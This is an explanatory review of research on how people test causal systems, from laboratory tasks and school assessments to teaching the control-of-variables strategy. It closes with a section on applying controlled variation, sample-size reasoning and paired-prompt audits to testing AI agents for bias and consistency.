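The interface was partly responsible, since nobody could hold the middle slider still while moving the first. But the sliders' movements still contained enough information to identify the links. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and a participant drags X from 0 to 100 and holds it there. Ignoring the jitter, after one second Y has reached 65 and Z only 26. If X, rather than Y, directly affected Z, Z would also have reached 65. When Davis and colleagues ran a full statistical analysis on the data participants had seen, it identified every link correctly.

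People seem instead to judge each pair of sliders separately. A model that does this fit 21 of the 30 participants best, while a model that considers the whole system fit four best. Judging pairs is a reasonable shortcut, since the pairwise model gets 89 percent of the links right. It goes wrong mainly when one variable affects another through a third.

Participants may have drawn the extra arrow because X does cause changes in Z, though indirectly. People similarly say that bringing wolves back to Yellowstone changed the ecosystem, even though many of the changes came about through elk. Davis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the instructions included a chain without the extra arrow. Whatever the reason, the arrow would mislead anyone who relied on the diagram, because it implies that X would still affect Z if somebody held Y fixed.

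### Positive testing

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. A typical participant guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, was told each time that they fit, and announced the guess as the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but doesn't go up by two, would have revealed the mistake.

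These participants were using positive testing, which means they chose probes that should produce the effect if their current guess was right. Wason saw this as a failure to look for evidence against the guess. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that a positive test can refute a guess, because the expected effect may not appear. How likely a positive test is to refute a wrong guess depends on how the guess is wrong.

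Suppose a panel has 100 buttons, some of which open a door, and a person guesses that ten particular buttons do. The person can press one of those ten (a positive test) or one of the other 90. The table shows the chance that one random press reveals an error in the guess.

| What is true | Press a button in the guess | Press a button outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buttons work, 5 of them in the guess | 50% | 6% |
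| 50 buttons work, including all 10 in the guess | 0% | 44% |

Positive testing is efficient in the top row because working buttons are rare, so a button outside the guess will probably do nothing whether the guess is right or wrong. In the bottom row, every button in the guess works, but so do some outside it, and no number of positive tests can reveal this. Wason's participants were in the second situation, since every set that went up by two would have received a "yes."

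In a causal network, the intervention expected to produce the most effects may produce the same effects under every explanation. Suppose X always turns on Y, and the question is whether X or Y turns on Z. Turning on X turns on all three in either case. Turning on Y answers the question, because Z then turns on only if Y causes it.

Bramley and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis asked people to decide between two candidate networks. People often used positive testing, turning on the component with the most direct and indirect effects, averaged over the two networks, even when this couldn't distinguish the networks. They did so more often under time pressure, but were more likely to choose informative tests in a set of problems designed to make positive testing fail. Positive testing therefore seems to be a low-effort default that people can abandon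 when it doesn't work.

The needless tests on the switch boxes fit the same pattern. A person can identify the one working switch by eliminating all the others, without seeing the light come on. In Coenen and colleagues' second experiment, six of the seven people in this position ran another test anyway, compared with six of the 48 who had seen the light. Forgetting earlier results doesn't explain this well, because people who had identified the one broken switch by elimination didn't tend to check it. Checking it would have meant turning on only that switch and seeing nothing happen, and people seem to care more about producing an effect than its absence.

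The extra test wasted money because the box never failed and certainly had one working switch. Outside the laboratory, it can be a sensible precaution. Finding a fault by elimination depends on having a complete list of candidates, and testing the last candidate checks whether the list is complete.

### Expectations carried from one system to the next

People who meet a new system have usually used a similar one before. In *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, Jiang and Lucas (2022) asked whether people use the general rules they learn from one system to choose better interventions on the next. Participants put blocks on a machine to find out which were "blickets," the blocks that could make it light up. Some machines needed only one blicket, while others needed at least two together.

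The best test depends heavily on which rule applies. Suppose a person knows that three of six blocks are blickets, but not which three. The expected information gain, in bits, is then:

| Blocks on the machine | One blicket is enough | Two blickets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.72 |

Under the second rule, testing one block at a time provides no information, and the best test uses three blocks. Someone who doesn't know which rule applies could start by testing two blocks together, which is equally informative under either rule.

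Jiang and Lucas assigned 212 people to eight conditions. Participants practiced on one or two machines and then used a final machine with six blocks. The final machine followed either the same rule as the practice machines or the other rule. Jiang and Lucas predicted that practice with the same rule would help people choose more efficient tests and identify the blickets more accurately, that practice with the other rule would hinder both, and that more practice would strengthen these effects. They report that the broad trends in participants' behavior supported their account.

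A second experiment compared Jiang and Lucas's full account, in which people choose some tests partly to learn a rule that will help them later, with simpler alternatives. In one, people start afresh with every machine. In another, they assume throughout that one blicket is enough. In a third, they try only to identify the current blickets and learn about the rule by accident. Jiang and Lucas conclude that the comparison supports their full account.

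In Coenen and colleagues' last experiment, by contrast, people hardly changed their testing habits over five boxes. This may be because testing switches one at a time on a box with one working switch is slow but succeeds, so nothing prompts people to reconsider. Testing blocks one at a time on a machine that needs two blickets never produces a response. A person who then tries a combination can discover the rule, but someone who is sure that one blicket is enough will conclude that none of the blocks is a blicket.

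## School assessments and training studies: who tests systematically and whether it can be taught

Most of the laboratory experiments had at most a few hundred participants, many of them university students. School assessments reach thousands of pupils at a time, including many who would never volunteer for an experiment. The software also saves every click, so researchers can study how a pupil explored a system as well as the diagram the pupil drew. These records show who tests systematically, but finding out whether the others could learn to requires an experiment in which some pupils get lessons and others don't.

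### From clicks to strategies

*ProcData* (2020), which presents software for analyzing such records, explains their format using the air conditioner task from the OECD's PISA assessment. Each click on "Apply" produces an entry with the positions of the three sliders and the time since the item began. The entry "1_-2_0" means the student moved the top slider one step up and the central slider two steps down, and left the bottom one alone. A short record might contain "1_0_0" at 4.9 seconds, a reset at 6.3 and "0_0_-2" at 10.6. This student never tested the central slider by itself, and so would get no credit under the usual rule for VOTAT (varying one thing at a time), which requires a separate test of every input.

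Stadler and colleagues distinguish two ways to analyze a log. Researchers can search the log for a strategy defined in advance, or they can look for recurring patterns without deciding beforehand what counts as a strategy. Most of the large studies use the first method and search for VOTAT.

Molnár and Csapó used a more detailed version of the first method. They labeled each trial according to what it could add to the pupil's knowledge at that point. In one of their problems, a pupil feeds an exhausted cat two foods, Miaow and Catnip, and watches how much it moves and purrs. One pupil made six trials:

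| Trial | Miaow | Catnip | What the trial adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | What the cat does without food |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Nothing new |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The effect of Miaow, with Catnip at zero |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Nothing new |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | The effect of Catnip, with Miaow at its earlier setting |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | Nothing new |

Neither output changed until the fifth trial, when both began to rise. Miaow therefore has no effect, and Catnip affects both activity and purring. The pupil had all the necessary information after five trials.

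Molnár and Csapó call an exploration "theoretically effective" if its trials together contain enough information to solve the problem, regardless of how the pupil interprets it. Their second measure gives two points for testing every input with all the others at zero, one point for testing only some inputs this way, and none otherwise. The cat's owner gets one point, despite having learned how the whole system works, because Miaow was still at 2 during the test of Catnip. The software keeps each input at its last setting until the pupil changes it, so earning both points takes the extra step of returning the previous input to zero.

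To find types of explorer, Molnár and Csapó looked at each pupil's points across several tasks with a method called latent class analysis. It assumes that the pupils belong to a few hidden groups and that each group has its own probability of earning each score on each task. If $\pi_k$ is the share of pupils in group $k$ and $x_j$ is a pupil's score on task $j$, the probability of a whole pattern of scores over $m$ tasks is

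$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(x_j \mid k)$$

The software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed patterns most likely. Suppose 30 percent of pupils belong to a group that isolates every input on 90 percent of tasks, and the rest belong to a group that does so on 10 percent. A pupil who isolates every input on all six tasks almost certainly belongs to the first group. A pupil who does so on three of the six fits both groups equally well, so the model gives a 70 percent chance of the second group because it contains 70 percent of pupils.

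The researchers also have to decide how many groups to allow. Statistical criteria help, but the number and descriptions of the groups have varied between studies, so a label such as "rapid learner" is best taken as a summary of a pattern, not as a fixed type of child.

### Hungarian pupils from grade 3 to grade 12

Molnár and Csapó tested 4,371 pupils from 50 Hungarian schools. They analyzed only problems without autonomous change, so nobody needed a zero-input trial. The table shows how many pupils gathered enough information to solve three of the problems, and how many of those pupils still failed.

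| Problem | Result | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–7 | Grades 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 output | Had enough information | 58% | 66% | 76% |
| | Failed despite having it | 20% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 inputs, 2 outputs | Had enough information | 33% | 45% | 54% |
| | Failed despite having it | 66% | 51% | 42% |
| 3 inputs, 3 outputs | Had enough information | 36% | 49% | 58% |
| | Failed despite having it | 60% | 53% | 39% |

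About 85 percent of the effective explorations used some form of VOTAT, so the upper figure in each pair roughly indicates how many pupils used it. Older pupils explored better, but even in the oldest group more than 40 percent did not gather enough information about the largest system.

Success on the simplest problem is weak evidence of exploration. The problem has two inputs, one output and two links, so a pupil who draws every possible arrow gets it right without running any trials. Among the youngest pupils who had not gathered enough information, 72 percent solved it. Only 3 percent of such pupils solved a problem with two inputs, two outputs and two links, where half of the possible arrows are wrong. About four in five of the youngest pupils who had gathered enough information also failed that problem.

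Many pupils collect the evidence and then get the answer wrong, and Molnár and Csapó suggest this is because exploring and concluding draw on different skills. A pupil needs combinatorial thinking to work through the settings systematically and inductive reasoning to get from the results to a rule, and may have the first without the second.

The way they define effective exploration probably also accounts for some of the failures. It includes trials that contain the answer only for somebody willing to do algebra. In one example, a pupil facing inputs A, B and C sets them to 0, 1 and 1, then to 0, -2 and -1. Suppose an output rises by 3 after the first trial and falls by 5 after the second. If $b$ and $c$ are the effects of B and C, then

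$$b + c = 3, \qquad -2b - c = -5$$

and so $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 1. A third trial that changes only A completes the picture. Few nine-year-olds will have solved these equations in the three minutes they had. Some may simply have moved the sliders about until they had passed through all the necessary settings, without noticing that they had.

Molnár and Csapó found that pupils who tested each input in an orderly sequence, with the others at zero, did much better than pupils whose exploration had no clear order. On the largest system, 79 percent of the orderly explorers in grades 3 to 5 succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the others. In grades 8 to 12, the figures were 91 and 27 percent. The younger pupils who explored systematically were therefore far more likely to succeed than the older pupils who didn't, and much of the difference between age groups comes from how many pupils explore systematically.

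The latent class analysis produced four to six groups, depending on age:

| Pattern across the tasks | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–7 | Grades 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not isolate inputs | 40.5% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| Rarely isolated inputs | 23.6% | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| Sometimes did on the easiest tasks, rarely on complex ones | 24.7% | 26.2% | – |
| Usually did on the easiest tasks, rarely on complex ones | – | 10.3% | 17.6% |
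| Began badly but learned quickly | – | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Consistently isolated inputs | 11.1% | 14.2% | 26.3% |

Most of the pupils in the middle rows understood the principle well enough to apply it to two inputs, but not to larger systems. About a third of the oldest group never isolated an input.

The name "Grades 8–12" is misleading, however, because the group contains 942 eighth-graders and only 274 pupils from the four grades above. The results therefore provide little evidence about how exploration develops after age 14. The study also compared children of different ages at one time, so the differences between age groups may not reflect how any one child develops.

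University students do much better. Wu and Molnár (2022), in *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective*, classified 84.3 percent of 1,343 new students at a Hungarian university as proficient users of the strategy and only 6.5 percent as non-performing. Age probably does not explain the whole increase from 26 to 84 percent, because universities select for the abilities that these tests measure, and fewer than half of the university's first-year students took part, all of them volunteers who could earn a course credit. Laboratory studies that test only undergraduates will therefore give far too favorable a picture of how people in general explore.

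### The PISA air conditioner and differences between countries

In the best-known analysis of a school log, *Computer-Generated Log-File Analyses as a Window into Students' Minds?* (2015), Samuel Greiff, Sascha Wüstenberg and Francesco Avvisati searched the PISA 2012 records of the air conditioner item for VOTAT and compared its use with students' results. Students who used it were much more likely to solve the item. They also did better on the PISA problem-solving test as a whole, and *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* reports that this strong correlation held for countries as well as individuals. *Double-checks or better no repeated steps?* (Ruby, Weise and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.67 and 0.61 between VOTAT and performance from this analysis.

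A student's strategy and success on the same item are bound to be somewhat correlated, because a student who changes all the sliders together is unlikely to draw the right diagram except by luck. The marking may strengthen this correlation, since the strategy a student showed counted toward the score on some items, according to *Automatic Scoring of Items in PISA 2012 Problem Solving* (2018). The correlation between strategy and performance on the rest of the test is more informative because the other items were different problems, but it could also reflect reasoning ability, familiarity with computers or willingness to make an effort on an ungraded test.

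Comparisons between countries are harder still to interpret. A country where many students use VOTAT may teach experimental design well, or it may have good schools in general. Sample sizes also limit how precisely countries can be ranked. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* analyzes the item's public file, which covers 30,224 students from 42 countries and economies, but only 425 from the United States and 1,855 from Australia. If half of the American students used a strategy, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, and larger after accounting for similarities between students in the same school.

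In a study by Molnár and others, described by Ruby and colleagues, Hungarian students explored more effectively than Jordanian students and also ran more trials. Both samples contained a group that never explored well and a group that kept starting over and learned slowly. Only the Hungarian sample had proficient and rapid-learning groups, and the best Jordanian group was "almost proficient."

OECD's *Problem solving* reports that 11 percent of 15-year-olds in its member countries were top performers in PISA, who could explore a complex problem systematically, plan a solution in several steps and adjust the plan as results came in. This standard requires more than VOTAT, so a student may well know how to isolate an input and still fall short of it. About one in five students could solve at most straightforward problems in familiar settings.

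American science tests show worse results for the basic skill. *Using process features to investigate scientific problem-solving in large-scale assessments* examines tasks from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal program that tests samples of American pupils. On two tasks that required a fair test, more than 70 percent of fourth- and eighth-graders failed to control the variables properly. In one, the most common mistake was to place trees low, midway and high on a mountain, when their position should have stayed the same while something else varied. The Hungarian figures may look better partly because those pupils could keep clicking for three minutes and only needed to include the right trials somewhere among the wrong ones, while the American pupils had to submit a finished design.

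### Reasoning ability and strategy

Pupils who explore well also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Ruby and colleagues cite correlations of 0.17 to 0.64 between intelligence and the use of effective strategies. Wu and Molnár gave their university students tests of inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a series of figures or numbers) and combinatorial reasoning (listing every combination that a rule allows). The proficient explorers had the highest inductive scores, followed by the rapid learners, then the students who began well but did not persist, and then the non-performers.

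Ruby and colleagues describe research by Lotz and others in which more intelligent pupils explored more effectively, and those who explored more effectively went on to solve more problems. Statistically, strategy explained some of the link between intelligence and success. These results are consistent with reasoning ability causing people to find the strategy, but they don't establish it, because nobody assigned the pupils their intelligence or their strategy. Good science teaching could raise both scores, and a pupil who doesn't care about the test will do badly on both.

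The changes within a single session are better evidence that some pupils work the strategy out for themselves. Ruby and colleagues gave German pupils in grades 10 and 11 five problems in a row and analyzed the 469 who attempted all of them. The pupils explored more effectively over the five problems, although nobody taught them how. The test may have helped them, however, because a MicroDYN item displays the correct diagram when it moves on to the steering phase. A pupil who drew the wrong arrows can then see that the exploration failed.

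Ruby and colleagues also counted the trials a pupil ran beyond the minimum. In the linear systems they used, repeating a test adds no information. They expected clever pupils to realize this and stop early, and pupils generally did become more economical as they went on. The groups that explored more effectively scored higher on intelligence and problem solving, but among the remaining groups, economy was less consistently related to these scores.

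Earlier findings on extra trials also conflict. Ruby and colleagues report one study in which pupils who double-checked their necessary trials performed best overall, and another in which extra trials were associated with success on hard problems and failure on easy ones. Repeating a trial can help a pupil who has forgotten the first result or is unsure they read it correctly. It is also the only way to find out whether the system produces the same result twice.

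All of this concerns how well pupils use one strategy on problems where it works. In *Unsuccessful and successful complex problem solvers*, Nicolay, Krieger and colleagues (2023) coded every action of 1,276 participants on six varied tasks and recorded which combination of strategies each person used on each task. This is closer to what exploring a real system requires. If only VOTAT were scored, someone who never ran a zero-input trial would get full marks, even on a system that needed one.

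### Teaching children to control variables

The standard experiment on teaching is Zhe Chen and David Klahr's *All Other Things Being Equal* (1999). In it, 87 children in the second, third and fourth grades, aged about seven to ten, compared pairs of springs, ramps and sinking objects to find out which features affected the result. For example, a child could choose the slope, surface, starting point and ball for each of two ramps, then see which ball rolled farther.

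Chen and Klahr divided the children into three groups. The first group received a lesson in which the experimenter showed good and bad comparisons and explained why only the good ones could give a clear answer. These children also had to explain their own comparisons. The second group had to explain their comparisons but received no lesson, and the third group had neither the lesson nor the explaining. Only the lesson substantially improved the comparisons that children designed.

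Age mainly affected how widely the children could apply the lesson. Second-graders could apply it to the material they had learned it on but had difficulty with a new kind of apparatus. Third- and fourth-graders managed the new apparatus a few days later. On a written test about quite different situations seven months afterward, only the fourth-graders still showed a benefit. Molnár and Csapó cite the experiment as evidence that the skill develops little through handling objects alone.

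In later trials, teaching generally worked. *Teaching the Control-of-Variables Strategy* (Martin Schwichow and colleagues, 2016) combined 72 studies and found a mean effect of 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.69. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average pupil taught the strategy would do better than about 73 percent of pupils who weren't. The effect is respectable for a school intervention, but the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

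Effects were larger when teachers demonstrated a good experiment or created a conflict in the pupil's mind, for instance by pointing out that a confounded comparison could support the opposite conclusion equally well. The format of the final test also considerably affected the results. This makes it harder to judge how much pupils learned, because a program may look better or worse depending on whether they have to choose a good experiment from a list or set one up. The evidence for the two teaching features is also weaker than the evidence for the mean effect, since teachers who use demonstrations may differ in other ways from those who don't.

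People have long argued about whether children should instead discover the principle for themselves. In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Milena Nigam (2004) gave half of their third- and fourth-graders a direct lesson with ramps and let the other half experiment with the same ramps unguided. Afterward, 40 of the 52 children who had the lesson could reliably design good comparisons, compared with 12 of the 52 who explored alone. A week later, the children judged other pupils' science posters. Those who had mastered the strategy by themselves did no better than those who had learned it from the lesson, so discovery did not seem to produce a deeper understanding.

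The discovery group had very little time, though. In *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery* (2007), David Dean and Deanna Kuhn followed small groups of fourth-graders for several months. Some had only a direct lesson, some worked for about ten weeks on problems that required controlled comparisons, and some did both. The lesson alone did not produce lasting skill, and children who practiced without it eventually did about as well as those who had both. Dean and Kuhn concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient.

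The two results are compatible because a lesson teaches most children the strategy quickly, but only long practice keeps them using it. Adults can also learn it through practice, as the undergraduates in Vollmeyer's first tank experiment did over several rounds, though instruction helps them too. A school with one science period to spare has a strong reason to choose the direct lesson.

These studies show that many pupils who don't control variables can learn to. But a pupil who changes several variables at once hasn't necessarily failed to understand something, because children adapt their tests to the number of causes they expect.

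### Unclear intentions and untested systems

Researchers have to infer the reasons for the actions in a log. Molnár and Csapó describe their orderly explorers as "aware," but they inferred this from the order of the trials and did not ask anyone what they were doing. In one of their examples, a pupil mixing a fruit drink tested one powder alone in the first trial and the other alone in the sixth. They classed the exploration as unaware because the two tests were so far apart. The pupil might have been moving the controls at random, or might have set a plan aside out of curiosity about something else and returned to it later.

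Automated interpretation does not remove the difficulty. *ClickSight* (2026), which uses language models to describe students' strategies from their clicks, includes two readings of what appears to be the same student's work in a simulated chemistry laboratory. According to one, the student changed the width of a sample container while the light's wavelength and the solution's concentration were also changing, and so did not control the variables. According to the other, the student kept both constant and controlled the variables very well. The readings also give different ranges for the widths the student tried. A researcher could settle this disagreement by checking the settings in the log, but the settings don't show whether the student meant to hold something constant.

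The training studies have a different limit, which is that they mostly teach and test on systems whose variables the experimenter has already identified and labeled. A child with two ramps knows that four things can vary and that each has two settings. A person facing an unfamiliar system first has to work out what the inputs are, and lessons about controlled comparison don't help with a variable that nobody has thought of. Molnár and Csapó describe a study by Kuhn and others in which 91 sixth-graders had to judge the joint influence of five variables on an outcome. Most considered only one or two of the five as possible causes, and controlling variables is of limited use to pupils who then forget that several can matter together.

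Noise also gets little attention. A ball does not roll exactly the same distance twice, but the differences in these lessons are usually large enough to see in one trial, so pupils rarely have to decide how often to repeat a test before believing the result. MicroDYN has no noise, so pupils never face that decision there. Some studies even count extra trials as inefficient, though repeating tests would be useful in a noisy system.

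The standard MicroDYN items also lack interactions. Ruby and colleagues mention a strategy for finding interactions, holding one input constant while varying the others, but their pupils had no occasion to use it. The American science assessment comes closer to testing for interactions with its "exhaustive" tests, which require students to run every relevant combination. One test had four combinations, as with the two-switch lamp, so VOTAT from a fixed baseline would have covered only three. *Using process features to investigate scientific problem-solving in large-scale assessments* reports that over 80 percent of twelfth-graders failed these tests, and that a common mistake was to submit only one of the four combinations.

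## Controlled variation applied to AI agents

A person can vary one thing at a time (VOTAT) with an AI agent, even without sliders, by changing one part of a request, keeping the rest the same and comparing the responses. VOTAT works in microworlds partly because their designers provide conditions that an agent may not meet.

| Condition | In a typical microworld | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
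| Separable inputs | Each slider moves by itself | Changing one input also changes others |
| Mostly additive effects | The effects of the inputs add up | An effect at the baseline may not hold elsewhere |
| Repeatable responses | The same settings always give the same output | A single trial can't show whether a change had an effect |
| A reset | A button restores the starting values | Earlier trials affect later ones |
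| Indifference to testing | The same equations run in every trial | Results may not apply to ordinary use |

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models don't fully meet any of these conditions, although how far they fall short varies a lot between models and tasks. Testers can compensate for some of these shortfalls, as audits of hiring decisions show.

### Audits that change only a name

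In a paired-prompt audit, researchers give a model the same application under different names and compare its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the design to a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent employers fictitious résumés, and callback rates differed substantially with the name's racial associations.

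Some audits have found that language models favor minority applicants, and others have found that the models penalize them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several of these audits, including one with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favored White female-sounding names. The results may differ because the questions took different forms. In a study of charitable aid, the same models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side.

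Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this explanation in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, all without demographic information, and submitted each application under 40 different names. There were five names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests.

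The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants. The rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. But Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study.

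A result of "no difference" means little unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 positions, they measured 0.48, but when they added 0.10, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. So the audit can detect large disparities, but it can't reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute. With another 12,000 ranked candidates, they could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest in the aid study for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

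The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Candidates at the top gained 0.11 positions, more than any racial group gained or lost on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who wrote the applications for their own audit, *AgentFairBench*, describe a mistake that is easy to make when scores vary from run to run. They had compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two identical runs. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is usually larger than the gap between two, even if the names have no effect. For normally distributed scores, the ratio of the average gaps is

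$$\frac{E(R_6)}{E(R_2)} = \frac{2.53}{1.13} \approx 2.25$$

An early draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity, but nearly all of it came from this difference. After correcting the method, Morla and colleagues analyzed 7,909 decisions by four models. They found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, where names suggesting White men scored lowest.

### What counts as one thing

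Changing a name can change several things at once, whereas moving the slider for training C changes only training C. A name that suggests a person's race may also suggest their social class and may be more or less familiar than other names. Morla and colleagues point out that no audit based on names can fully separate these signals, so any difference in the results reflects their combined effect.

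In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. The requests conveyed the user's race through a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation or a translation into African American English. They measured how much each response differed from the response without a cue, then compared these differences across cues.

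The cues did not all have matching effects, as they should if each were a way of setting the same input. The effects of names from different lists correlated at 0.99, but those of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49. On average, cues of different types for the same racial group correlated at 0.66, while cues of the same type for different groups correlated at 0.98. How a request conveyed race therefore affected the response more than which race it conveyed. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favor Black users with some cues and disfavor them with others.

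Ordinary rewording has the same problem. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an angry tone affects an agent, and replaces "Could you tell me when my refund will arrive?" with "Where is my money?" The new message is angrier, but it is also shorter and no longer mentions a refund. The tester can write several angry messages that differ in other respects and check whether they all have the same effect. The tester also can't set tone or length to zero, as with a slider, because every message has some of both. Vohra and Ravikiran dealt with part of the problem by including applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby.

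Even careful experimenters can accidentally change two things at once. Vohra and Ravikiran also tried rewording their instructions, and at first the new wording seemed to turn the small advantage for Black names into a disadvantage of 0.32 points. But the names in this part of the study were on different applications, and those with Black names had weaker ratings to begin with. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

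### Choosing what to vary

In a microworld, the participant also knows what the inputs are. An agent may respond to anything in a message, so the tester has to come up with the list of inputs.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed features that might affect a decision. Their program then created pairs of applications, one with more of a feature and one with less, discarded features whose edits also changed something else, and tested the rest on 766 to 2,500 applications. It tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions.

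The program found effects of gender and race that researchers had already identified by hand. It also found effects they had not looked for, such as those of Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. One model, QwQ-32B, had an acceptance rate 4 percentage points higher for job applicants when their résumés showed stronger Spanish. Such a search probably still misses some effects, because it covers only features that a language model considers plausible after reading the applications. For example, a model reading résumés is unlikely to suggest the applicant's position in a list.

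### Wording and format

Some influential features are not obviously inputs. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates examples in a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The wording of a prompt can also change the result of an experiment that isn't about wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much an assertive statement in the prompt sways a model's answer, and found an effect of 42.5 percentage points with one phrasing, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a separate test, the small model Qwen3-8B chose a particular answer 70.8 percent of the time with the original wording and 4.2 percent with a paraphrase. For *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people wrote 12 ways of putting pressure on small models that had answered factual questions. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29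 percentage points less often with these than with the standard wording, so a study that used only the standard wording would have made them look unusually easy to sway.

Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal whether a model's answer is sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that had to pick 20 genes from a dataset. Some gave nearly the same list every time they received the same prompt, but a very different list when the prompt changed slightly.

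Part of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers mark the answers. A program that looks for "Answer: B" will mark "I would choose B" as wrong. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hua and others showing that such rigid marking exaggerates the effect of wording.

Some models are also much less sensitive to wording than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on five paraphrases of each task and found that robustness varied widely, with modest improvement in the latest models. Most handled failing tools better than rephrased instructions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, two paraphrases made no detectable difference once the applications matched. A tester can't assume in advance how sensitive a new agent will be, and so has to repeat at least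 the important comparisons with several wordings.

### Identical requests with different results

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can often turn this off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, but the results may still vary. Rabanser and colleagues explain that rounding errors depend on things like how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one word, and the words after it depend on that change.

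To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and calculated

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

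*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each. The agent completed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times. An average score can hide such variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores of five identical runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, yet half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

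This makes a single comparison nearly worthless. Suppose an agent approves 90 percent of refund requests regardless of their tone. If a tester sends one polite request and one angry one, the chance that the agent approves exactly one of them is

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

Nearly one such test in five would therefore suggest that tone matters. The number of runs needed depends on the question. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs for each combination it tested on a single coding task, to see the whole distribution of results.

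### An invented refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to decide on refunds, and a tester wants to know whether the size of the request or the customer's language affects its decisions. The agent's true approval rates, which the tester doesn't know, are:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| **Small amount** | 90% | 89% |
| **Large amount** | 88% | 40% |

The tester first has to decide how many requests to send. To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real change, each condition needs about

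$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

or about 200 runs per condition.

A tester who uses VOTAT starts with small requests in the first language, then changes only the amount and then only the language. This takes 600 runs and will probably show no significant effect of either, since it would take about 3,800 runs per condition to distinguish 88 percent from 90. The tester could reasonably conclude that the agent treats everyone alike. A 2 by 2 factorial design adds the fourth combination, where the problem is so large that fewer than 20 runs would probably reveal it. The interaction is

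$$40 - 88 - 89 + 90 = -47$$

percentage points. If the effects simply added up, the agent would approve 87 percent of large requests in a second language.

Reviewing ordinary requests might not reveal the problem either. If one request in ten is large and, independently, one in ten is in a second language, only one in 100 is both. The overall approval rate would be 89.2 percent, compared with 89.7 percent without the interaction.

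Sending the same requests in both conditions, as paired-prompt audits do, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the agent always decides a given request the same way within each condition, and the change switches 10 percent of requests from approval to refusal and none from refusal to approval. About 76 pairs are then enough to detect the fall in the approval rate from 90 to 80 percent. But if chance alone determines which requests the agent refuses, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs, and the tester needs about 200 pairs.

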